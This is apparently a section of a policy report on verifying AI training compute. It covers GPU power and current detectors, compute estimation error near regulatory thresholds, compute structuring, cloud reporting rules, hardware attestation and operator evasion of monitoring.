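For inference, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded models reading prompts but not writing replies. This made their test harder in one respect, because reading a prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy in much the same way as the forward pass of training. But the 97% figure doesn't cover models generating text, which is most of what users see a chatbot do.

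### New GPUs and other people's recordings

A verifier can't record every program on every type of chip in advance, so a useful detector has to work on hardware it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by training the classifier on eight GPU models and testing it on the ninth, holding out each model in turn. It was 100% accurate on every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another.

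The classifier needed this variety. When it learned from a single data-centre GPU model, it was still more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models. But when it learned from a single consumer GPU model, it often classified fewer than half of the windows correctly on data-centre hardware.

The detector sometimes did better on a GPU model it had not learned from than on one it had. For the laptop chip, it scored 95% when it learned only from other programs on the same chip, and 100% when it learned from the other eight GPU models, probably because those GPUs had run many of the same programs. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the detector can recognise familiar programs on a new chip, which is easier than recognising new ones there. All nine models came from Nvidia. Rahman and Tajdari did not test chips from AMD or Huawei, or those that Google and Amazon design for their own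 data centres.

Kimpson independently tested Gargiulo and Kulp's detector by applying two of their published classifiers to new recordings from the same model of GPU. The classifier that had learned only from undisguised work wrongly flagged 2.4% of the windows in which a model was reading prompts as training. The one that had also learned from examples of disguised training wrongly flagged all of them.

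The recordings differed in several ways. Kimpson's language model had 168 million parameters, about a twenty-fourth the size of the smallest in the original study, and the two set-ups sampled and filtered the current differently. The failure therefore doesn't refute the 97%, but it suggests that the figure applies to new models recorded in the same way in the same laboratory, and that a verifier would have to retest a detector on the recordings it meant to use. Kimpson also observed that the verifier could not have predicted from either classifier which of the two results to expect.

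### What the two sensors miss, and what they cost

| | Built-in readings | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Signals | Nine | One |
| Readings of each signal | One a second | About ten million a second |
| Raw numbers per window | 270 in 30 seconds | About 50 million in five seconds |
| Extra equipment | None | A probe and recorder on the monitored GPU |
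| Who controls the sensor | The operator, unless the chip has added safeguards | The verifier |

The built-in readings cover more aspects of a job, including memory use, which a current probe can't measure directly. But they are slow, and the power reading is incomplete. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared it with an external meter and found that the A100 and H100, two common data-centre GPUs, sample their power only a quarter of the time. When they ran the same short program four times on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Averaging over 30 seconds should smooth out some of this. Rahman and Tajdari checked their own readings against a smart plug on a desktop computer, and for undisguised work the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the GPU reported. That is reassuring about averages, but they tested a consumer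 GPU, not an A100 or H100.

The probe captures events that last a few thousandths of a second, but it responds only to changes in the current, not to its steady level. It also misses the power, up to 75 watts according to Yang and colleagues, that reaches the GPU through the slot connecting it to the computer.

Any recent Nvidia GPU can supply built-in readings, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job. Software monitoring can provide more detail, but one method cited by Rahman and Tajdari adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours, which no data centre would accept for continuous monitoring.

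A probe doesn't slow the job either, but somebody has to install it, protect it from interference and probably keep staff on site. If every GPU needed its own probe, the 29,000-chip training run described earlier would need 29,000 probes. A verifier could fit them to a random sample of GPUs, much as Shavit's inspectors would sample chips, though neither study tests this. The recording equipment could also be simpler than the experiment's. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. The advantage of a probe is that its readings don't pass through the operator's software, where the operator could forge them.

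### What the readings reveal about a customer

Rahman and Tajdari chose their readings to protect privacy, but someone can still use them to learn about a customer's work. Tang and colleagues used very similar measurements, taken about nine times a second, to work out which of 26 types of network a job was training. Even without a classifier, the readings show when a customer's chips are busy and how much memory the job needs. A cloud provider can usually see this already, so it would learn little more from a detector. But the same information might be quite valuable to a foreign inspector at a military or commercial data centre.

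A fast current probe could be more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2022 experiment in which researchers inferred a network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, which is roughly where Gargiulo and Kulp place their probe. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model process each token. These results don't show that a verifier's probe could do the same in a working data centre, but an operator would have reason to worry about millions of raw measurements a second leaving the building.

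The verifier doesn't need to keep the recordings. A sealed device next to the GPU could calculate the 30 features, pass on the detector's result and delete the recording, or it could sample more slowly from the start. Either would reduce what an inspector could learn. The operator would have to be confident that the device did only what the verifier promised, so both sides would need a way to check it.

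### From eight chips to thousands

Rahman and Tajdari's largest experiments used eight GPUs in one machine. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, as did Kimpson. Eight of the chips assumed earlier would perform about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly 1/360 of the EU's 10^25 threshold and 1/3,600 of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws.

Real training runs near the thresholds are much larger. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model developed in Switzerland, puts the training of its 70-billion-parameter version at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Its developers estimate that this would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta has since built much bigger clusters. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*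 (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt data centre with 83,000 GPUs, which Meta's engineers planned around training jobs that use all of them.

Training at this scale could be easier or harder to recognise. The chips in a large run have to exchange results constantly, and Rahman and Tajdari found that this traffic helped their detector on eight-GPU machines. They expect it to help on larger systems too. But the links between machines differ from the links inside one, and developers divide very large models among chips in ways that an eight-GPU experiment can't reproduce. The readings from each chip could therefore vary over time in ways that don't appear in the detector's training data.

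Large runs also produce a signal that a single GPU can't. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a study of how to smooth power swings in data centres, tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs may calculate in lockstep and then pause together to exchange results. These pauses come every few seconds, and each can cut a large cluster's power draw by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second. A meter on the building's power supply might detect that cycle without sensors on individual chips.

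Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data because they had no measurements from a real facility. Their method follows the repeating cycle as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Because the simulated cycle lasted only about a second, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, twice as many as Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses.

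Real power data would be messier. Ardestani and colleagues report that readings from the power supplies in Meta's racks were consistently too high, so the team corrected them with sensors further up the line. The simulation also depends on its designers' assumptions about inference, because they had to build their own model of its power use. They gave the main job 90% of the AI hardware's peak power, so the 96% applies to a data centre where one job dominates. Other equipment with a regular cycle could also trigger the detector.

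## From detecting training to measuring it against a threshold

Suppose a detector correctly reports that 3,000 chips in a data centre spent 100 days training. At the speed assumed earlier, they carried out just over 10^25 operations. If all of those operations went into one model, the developer has crossed the EU's threshold. If they were spread evenly over twenty models, none of the models comes close. If they went into one model already trained elsewhere with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the developer has also crossed the American threshold of 10^26. The detector gives the same result in all three cases. To apply a threshold rule, the verifier also has to find out how much compute the chips used, which model it went into, and how much other compute went into that model at other times, under other accounts or at other sites.

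### Estimating compute

The basic calculation is a multiplication. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud providers work out each customer's compute as

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

A provider can take the number of chips and the hours from its bills, and the peak speed from the chip's specification. Utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips actually reach, is harder to determine, and the estimate is only as accurate as that figure. The 3,000 chips did just over 10^25 operations if utilisation was 40%, but half as many if it was 20%.

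Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, distinguish theoretical estimates, which assume a utilisation rate, from empirical ones, which measure it. In one theoretical estimate, they calculate that a 10^26-operation run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But with the usual peak figure for an H100, 989 trillion operations a second, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The gap presumably comes from a different assumption about peak speed, and it gives an idea of how much two theoretical estimates made in good faith can differ.

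Counters on a chip can be used to measure its utilisation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Nvidia uses on its own clusters. One counter records the share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units are working, and another gives the clock speed. If the units work in half of the cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is about 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The method works for both training and inference, and doesn't require access to the customer's code. In controlled tests, after a correction for padding that the chip adds to awkwardly sized calculations, it came within two percentage points of the true figure, which is an error of up to 5% at 40% utilisation.

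Across 608 production training jobs, the correlation between the counters and the figures reported by the training software was only 0.78, and some of the disagreement came from errors in the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% utilisation when the counters showed 26%, because its formula for counting operations didn't fit the model's design. A developer relying on that formula would have unintentionally doubled its compute figure. Assuming a default utilisation can cause an equally large error. When Nvidia reviewed a group of its clusters, training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks, so assuming 40% would have doubled the compute estimate.

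It is also possible to work backwards from energy. In 2026 a researcher tried this on two linked V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, using three signals: power draw, how busy the memory was, and the traffic on the link between the GPUs. The simplest version of the estimator takes the energy a job used above the idle level, subtracts what went on other things, and divides the rest by the energy cost of an operation:

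operations ≈ (energy above idle − memory traffic − link traffic − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation

Say a job uses 300,000 joules above idle, of which 60,000 go to moving data and overhead, and each trillion operations uses 4 joules. The estimated total is then 240,000 ÷ 4 = 60,000 trillion operations, or 6 × 10^16. The researcher found the energy requirements by running jobs whose operations a separate program had counted.

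The test used 88 configurations of a small language-model training program, which varied in width, depth, text length and other settings. In each of 200 rounds, the researcher calibrated the estimator on a random two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. The median error was 15.1%. Dropping the memory and link signals lowered the error to 12.9%, and replacing the formula with a small neural network that used all three signals lowered it to 10.4%. The median error rose to about 25% when the researcher tried to make the estimator undercount.

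This is a promising result for such a simple method, especially as power measurements alone provided most of the accuracy. But the test jobs ran on the same pair of GPUs as the calibration jobs, used the same number format and trained on random text. A verifier would have to recalibrate for each type of chip, and nobody knows how the error changes as the number of GPUs grows from two to 29,000.

### What a 10% error means near 10^26

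If we round the error to 10% and assume, generously, that no estimate is off by more, a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the American threshold, could be estimated at 1.045 × 10^26. A run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which breaks the rule, could be estimated at 9.45 × 10^25. The verifier can be sure that a run crossed the threshold only if the estimate is above 1.1 × 10^26, and sure that it didn't only if the estimate is below 9 × 10^25. For estimates in between, the verifier needs other evidence.

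A 10% error on a run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations is 10^25 operations, as large as an entire run at the European threshold. A developer with 10,000 chips would need 290 days to reach 10^26, so the error amounts to 29 days of training. Assuming a 10% error is also too generous, because the median error was 10.4% and half of the errors were larger.

Adding up many measurements reduces the relative error if the errors are independent. With 100 equal jobs and a typical random error of 10% on each, the error on the total is only about 1%, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Summing doesn't reduce a systematic error in the calibration, such as when a new chip uses less energy per operation than the verifier assumes. Systematic error is probably the bigger worry for a large training run, in which thousands of identical chips do much the same work for months.

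The EU guidelines also allow developers' own estimates to be off by up to 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. A model trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have an acceptable estimate of 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold. A regulator can ask for records whenever a run looks close. Under a ban, the parties could leave a margin by investigating every run estimated above 9 × 10^25, though they would then investigate some developers who had done nothing wrong.

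### Assigning compute to a model

Even a perfect count of the operations a customer's chips performed doesn't show how many went into training any one model. Heim and colleagues point out that the customer's total is still useful because it is an upper bound on any single job. A customer that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP at one provider can't have trained a 10^26 FLOP model there. A customer that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP could have, but it could also have trained thirty smaller models or run a chatbot. Very few customers have access to that much compute, so a provider can rule out nearly all of them from its billing records alone.

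For the few that remain, traffic between chips shows which chips were working together, even if the provider can't tell what they were doing. This divides a customer's total into jobs. But training one model usually takes more than one job. Runs stop when hardware fails and restart later. Developers also move runs to newer clusters and fine-tune the finished model elsewhere months later, and the state laws count that fine-tuning too. A file of weights, which one job saves and the next loads, connects these jobs.

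Cloud providers generally can't look inside that file. Heim and colleagues found that providers couldn't check such details without seeing customers' confidential code or data. They hoped that secure areas built into recent chips would eventually let customers prove particular facts about a job while keeping the rest private, but nobody had yet shown this working in commercial use. Until someone does, the link between a job and a model has to come from the developer's records.

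Developers don't always have those records either. A company that modifies someone else's model may not know how much compute the original took, and the EU's one-third rule depends on that figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines therefore provide substitute thresholds for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate it.

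### Structuring

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone who wants to deposit $27,000 without a report might make three deposits of $9,000. This is called structuring, and it is a crime in the United States even if the money was legally obtained. In compute structuring, an AI developer similarly splits or alters its workloads so that each stays below the reporting threshold, even though together they reach it.

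Banks deal with splitting by adding up each customer's transactions and sharing information with one another, and most proposals for compute copy this approach. But the parts of a training run are worth little unless they end up in one set of weights, whereas split deposits are still useful separately. Splitting is also less suspicious in AI, because honest developers routinely stop, restart and move their runs.

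The fullest analysis is by Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They consider training split into successive jobs, training divided among accounts or providers at the same time, and training disguised as other work. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of the most advanced models.
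- Providers can record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each job.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months, before the competition moves on.

The last assumption makes computing speed a useful clue. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 18 months takes about 5,300 of the chips assumed earlier, running continuously, so a provider can notice a customer computing at that rate long before the total reaches the threshold. Heim and colleagues had recommended tracking both speed and total compute for the same reason.

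In Seferis and Fist's method, the provider first labels each job as training, potentially training or not training, by asking the customer and comparing the job's compute, speed and network connections with cut-offs. The compute cut-off is far below the legal threshold because a job may be part of a larger training run. The provider then adds up the customer's training and potential training over every possible period, including jobs that ran side by side and exchanged data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer. Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting structuring is probably feasible and practical.

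The total is only reliable if each job is labelled correctly. If a model is trained in five jobs of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP each, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. If the provider labels one of those jobs as inference, the total drops to 8.8 × 10^25 and the customer appears to be under the threshold. A classifier that recognises each training job 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 0.95^5, or 77%, chance of labelling all five correctly. The opposite mistake, labelling inference as training, can make a customer who is under the threshold appear to be over it.

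Seferis and Fist would count a job as potential training if it exceeds any one of the cut-offs. They accept that this will cause some unnecessary inspections, which they expect to be affordable because so few companies can pay for training on this scale. That seems optimistic, because a popular chatbot also uses an enormous amount of compute. The biggest customers would be under inspection more or less permanently, and the inspectors would still have to work out which of their jobs were training.

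Seferis and Fist base all of this on reasoning about scenarios. They didn't run the method on a provider's logs or have anyone try to evade it, and they say public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent the training of the most advanced models. They also accept that new training methods could defeat it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor chips, is more cautious and warns that classification becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers.

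### What cloud providers have to report

The least realistic of the five assumptions is probably that providers share reports, which Seferis and Fist describe as only partly in place. The idea goes back to Heim and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks do to combat money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of customers' compute, verify what customers told regulators, and cut off those who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and learned that many already collected the data this would require, for billing and maintenance.

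Executive Order 14110 planned reports on foreign customers, which Heim and colleagues wanted to extend to domestic ones, but the order's rescission removed the instruction to require them. Researchers have kept proposing versions of the scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one by Egan and Heim in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at code or data. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a halfway warning would come at around 35 million. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers send each customer's total twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls. They think providers would also need a platform for sharing information with each other.

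Privacy is the usual objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites critics who consider customer identification by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules. Seferis and Fist propose that providers exchange customer codes instead of names. This might reduce the problem, but someone would still need to be able to match a code to a company.

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and the three state laws put their reporting duties on developers. US export controls are the rules that apply most directly to cloud providers, but they have a different purpose. For years they hardly applied to cloud computing, because BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chip export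 rule from January 2026 went a little further by requiring licence applicants to list remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, or owned by companies based there, according to its text in the Federal Register.

The larger change came on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing such services have 90 days to obtain a licence.

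This rule has its own threshold, which measures capacity. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would carry out just under 10^25 operations in a year and take more than ten years to reach 10^26. A customer from one of the listed countries counts towards the limit whether it uses the chips to train a model or serve a chatbot.

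The rule adds up capacity across data centres if their networks allow them to share resources and balance work as a single whole. These links don't show which jobs contributed to the same model, and the rule doesn't require that information. Morrison Foerster also describes a reporting duty, but it falls on exporters who ship chips without a licence to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A cloud provider could comply with the whole rule without calculating how much compute went into a customer's model.

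## Whether the readings can be trusted

The methods for recognising training and estimating its compute all assume that the readings come from the work the chip is actually doing. If the readings come from a different job, the detector can classify them perfectly and still be wrong about what the chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving a classifier does not help against an operator who can substitute readings.

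Suppose a verifier is 90% sure that the readings are genuine, and assumes that training would go unnoticed if they weren't. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate of 98.9% then falls to 0.9 × 98.9%, or 89%. A perfect classifier would raise that to only 90%, whereas securing the readings would bring it back to 98.9%. The verifier's 90% is also a guess about an opponent's abilities, which testing the classifier won't make more reliable.

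### Tenants and operators

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of opponent. The first is a tenant, who controls the programs that run on its rented GPUs but not the machine's operating system, the software that separates customers from one another, or the hardware. The provider collects the readings with software that the tenant can't reach, so the tenant can hide training only by changing the job itself. Whether that works depends on how accurate the detector is on disguised jobs.

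A verifier who relies on these readings has to assume that the tenant can't get past the barrier between it and the rest of the machine. That assumption is fairly safe, since cloud companies depend on keeping their customers apart, but some also rent out whole machines on which the customer installs the operating system. A regulator who gets the readings from a cloud provider must also assume that the provider is honest, and the provider may not want to report one of its largest customers.

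An operator controls all the software, decides when jobs run and can physically open the machine, and today's GPUs give a verifier little protection against tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 keeps no sealed record of its own use, and that someone with full control of the host computer can interfere with its counters. Unless the hardware prevents this, the verifier has to assume that the operator is passing on the readings truthfully, and an operator willing to break the compute rules has good reason to falsify the readings.

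### Three guarantees

Rahman and Tajdari write that their result "only holds if the counters themselves are trustworthy". Against an operator, they want three guarantees:

1. The monitoring software must get its readings from a source that the operator can't alter. This could be a protected area of the GPU, or firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) that the chip has checked before starting it.
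2. The readings must reach the verifier through an authenticated channel. The GPU signs each message with a secret key held in its hardware. The verifier uses a matching public key to check which chip sent the message and that nobody has changed it since. The verifier must also be able to tell that the message is new.
3. The monitoring software, including the classifier, must be the version that the verifier approved. *Secure boot* provides this by checking each piece of software for an approved signature before the machine runs it.

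The verifier needs signed readings, protection against false measurements, and a way to check that the detector has not been replaced. A signature shows which chip sent a number, but the number may still be false. Protecting the measurement is of little use if somebody can alter the reading on its way to the verifier, and neither protection helps if the operator has installed a more lenient detector.

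The verifier also needs a list of the chips that should be reporting, and a policy for those that stop. Chips fail, and machines go down for maintenance. If 1% of a 29,000-chip cluster were offline at any time, 290 chips would not be reporting. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could carry out 10^24 operations in 100 days. The verifier would therefore need an explanation for the missing reports, and would probably need to visit the site occasionally.

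### What exists in 2026

A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a feature built into or attached to a chip that lets someone check or limit how the owner uses the chip. The guarantees above would require several such mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it would establish | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed integrity checks | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | In commercial use |
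| Signed certificates for training jobs | Which code and data produced a model | Limited prototype |
| Location checks using signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Tamper-resistant compute meter | How many operations a chip has done | Proposed; no working prototype reported |
| Separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure | How much compute a job used, and on what data | Proposed |
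| Protected telemetry for a training detector | That the readings are genuine | Proposed |

Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from Nvidia, is probably the closest thing in operation to what Rahman and Tajdari want. As Nvidia describes it, the customer installs an open-source program on its machines to send power, temperature and utilisation readings to Nvidia's cloud. The GPU can also sign evidence about its firmware and configuration, which a separate Nvidia service compares with the expected values, daily or on demand. Only the two newest generations of data-centre GPU, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support these signed checks. The checks can show that a chip is genuine and correctly configured, but not that its power readings are true, because those readings pass through a program running on the customer's machine.

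Nvidia presented the service in December 2025 as optional, and said its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that, a year later, the company is making the service compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The requirement covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and the records feed into audits by BIS. It concerns which chips a company has and where they are, not what the chips are doing.

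Congress has concentrated on location too. The Chip Security Act, which legislators were considering in November for the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

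Location is the easier problem because no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a signed message from a server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

There is no similar physical shortcut for counting operations. The H100 already has counters that a meter could use, but the survey rates this as the weakest design against a determined opponent, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging. One alternative would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. At up to 40,000 transistors each, they would take up to about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Another would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure to supervise the AI chip, but all of the chip's traffic would pass through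 it, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If serious work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### How secure the chips are

Even finished mechanisms might not be secure. Baker and colleagues are sceptical about the security features in current AI chips, partly because of the record of similar features elsewhere. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for protecting computations and establishing trust in hardware. iPhones, by contrast, have become much harder to break into. But chip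 companies gain more from speed and early release than from security, and they usually can't repair a hardware flaw once they have sold the chip.

Monfared and colleagues add that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting GPUs from a cloud company, but a government that owns the data centre can attempt those attacks.

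*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for the lower standard of making tampering evident instead of impossible. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for signs of interference, much as nuclear inspectors check seals. This seems more achievable, but it requires the site visits that built-in monitoring was supposed to reduce, and it works only if tampering leaves a mark.

Someone also has to vouch for the chip's secret key, normally the manufacturer. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that hardware checks still require trust, because the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's endorsement. An American regulator checking an American company may accept Nvidia's word. But in an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on a chip designed by an American company, and American inspectors might have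 to rely on one from Huawei.

### A sensor that the verifier owns

A verifier that can't trust a chip's own readings can measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe does this, bypassing the operator's software. An operator who wants to change the probe's readings has to change the workload's electrical behaviour, which is harder than changing a number in a file.

Baker and colleagues see a broader advantage in separating AI hardware from verification hardware. An AI chip has to be fast, and its complexity makes it hard to secure, whereas a sensor can be slow, simple and cheap to replace. The verifier can also fit sensors to chips already in use.

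The verifier must also know that the probe is on the right cable, that nobody has tampered with the probe or its recorder, and that the operator has no unmonitored chips nearby. Besides keeping staff on site, the verifier could follow Baker and colleagues' suggestions to build the sensors through a supply chain it trusts, seal them in tamper-evident enclosures, and inspect a random sample.

Outside measurements could also help check the chips' own readings. A meter on a rack or building can't show what each GPU is doing, but the total power it records should roughly match what the GPUs report, plus cooling and other equipment. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator would find it harder to deceive monitors at several levels at once. They didn't test such a combination, and even if a meter for a 29,000-chip cluster were accurate to 2%, the power used by 580 chips would fall within its margin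 of error.

### Testing a chip without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues consider four situations. In one, the host computer and the GPU both run in the manufacturer's confidential-computing mode. In two others, the verifier can trust the host, or a protected part of it, but not the GPU. They focus on the fourth and hardest, in which the verifier can trust neither. Their method works without the chip's own readings. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle containing fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the chip is also busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

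Three of the tests keep the GPU calculating:

- In the search test, the GPU tries inputs to a scrambling function until one produces a result below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a solution takes 1/p attempts on average, but luck makes individual times vary about as much as the average itself. Averaging 100 puzzles reduces that variation to about 10%, so noticing a 20% slowdown takes roughly that many.
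- In the matrix test, each attempt uses the matrix-multiplication units that do most of the arithmetic in AI. On an H100, the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of them takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, or 0.18 seconds at the speed assumed earlier.
- In the sequential test, the GPU squares a large number again and again. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten the chain, and the times are much more regular.

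The researchers ran these tests alongside language models. On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, a model occupying 9 GB of memory delayed the search puzzles more than a model occupying 2 GB did. On the H100, larger models caused longer delays in the matrix test.

In the fourth test, the verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, 60 GB in the H100 experiment. At unpredictable times up to two minutes apart, it then sends a puzzle that the GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still there. Fetching the data from the computer's main memory added more than 350 milliseconds, and the two sets of response times were easy to tell apart. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU, its memory couldn't hold both the model and all the random data, so part of the data spilled into main memory and the answers came late.

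Over ten minutes, the three calculating tests increased power use, took up memory and noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test barely affected power or speed, but it took up 60 GB, three-quarters of the memory on a standard H100. Few companies would give that up on a chip they were using, so the test looks better suited to confirming that chips are idle, for example during an agreed pause, than to monitoring a working data centre.

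These experiments fall well short of demonstrating a training detector. The competing models were running inference, so the delays show that a chip is busy but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues don't give detection or false alarm rates, and they leave choosing cut-offs for each type of hardware to future work. They describe the tests as indicators of activity, not proof that a chip has carried out a particular computation. A verifier could still use the tests to question a claim that a chip was idle.

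### Objections from operators and states

The companies and governments under inspection also have reasons for distrust, including the worry that the readings could reveal trade secrets. The verifier could protect those secrets by analysing the readings on site and letting only the result leave.

One yes-or-no answer every 15 seconds comes to 5,760 bits a day per chip, or about 21 megabytes a day for 29,000 chips. A dishonest device would need about 118 years to smuggle out a model with 900 billion parameters, at one byte each, through those answers. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit easily into a single round of them. An operator might therefore insist on one answer a day for the whole site, and the verifier would then not know which chips had caused an alarm.

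Espionage and sabotage are harder to rule out. A monitoring device could contain a hidden transmitter or a way to shut down the machine next to it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, open design, watch the devices being made, scan them for additions and take a random sample apart. Inspectors would have an escort from the host country, as in nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues would also limit the devices' communications, in many cases by keeping them off the internet, so that nobody could send a command to all of them at once. They acknowledge that all this would be challenging, and scanning a computer chip that analyses data would be harder than scanning a simple sensor.

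States also object to mechanisms that can slow or disable chips remotely, because whoever holds that power could use it in an unrelated dispute. Proposals to require several governments to approve its use exist only in outline. A monitoring system doesn't need this power, and Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier could see chips being granted licences but couldn't block the licences.

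The cost depends heavily on whether existing chips have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At that price, replacing the 29,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $870 million. External sensors avoid this expense, although somebody still has to make, install and guard them.

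The replies also partly conflict. Publishing a device's design reassures the operator that the device contains no back door, but publishing the classifier as well would let the operator study it for weaknesses. The two sides could agree to publish the hardware design and keep the classifier sealed. The operator would then have to accept a program it couldn't read, with the limit on outgoing data as its only protection.

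## Results against listed evasion strategies

Even if the readings are genuine, an operator can still hide training with an *evasion strategy*, which changes the work itself so that the detector misclassifies the chips' power draw and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, invented such strategies, ran them on real GPUs and measured how often their detectors still flagged the training. The detection rates range from 0% to 100% and depend heavily on what the detector had learned from.

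### Three measurements

A detector's *catalogue* is the list of evasion strategies that its designers thought of and tested. For a catalogue of 20 strategies, there are three detection rates a verifier might want to know:

1. The rate on strategies in the training data. The designers record examples of all 20 strategies, train the detector on them and see how often it flags those strategies.
2. The rate on a listed strategy held out of the training data. The designers train the detector on 19 strategies and test it on the twentieth, then repeat this until they have held out each strategy once.
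3. The rate on a strategy that nobody has listed.

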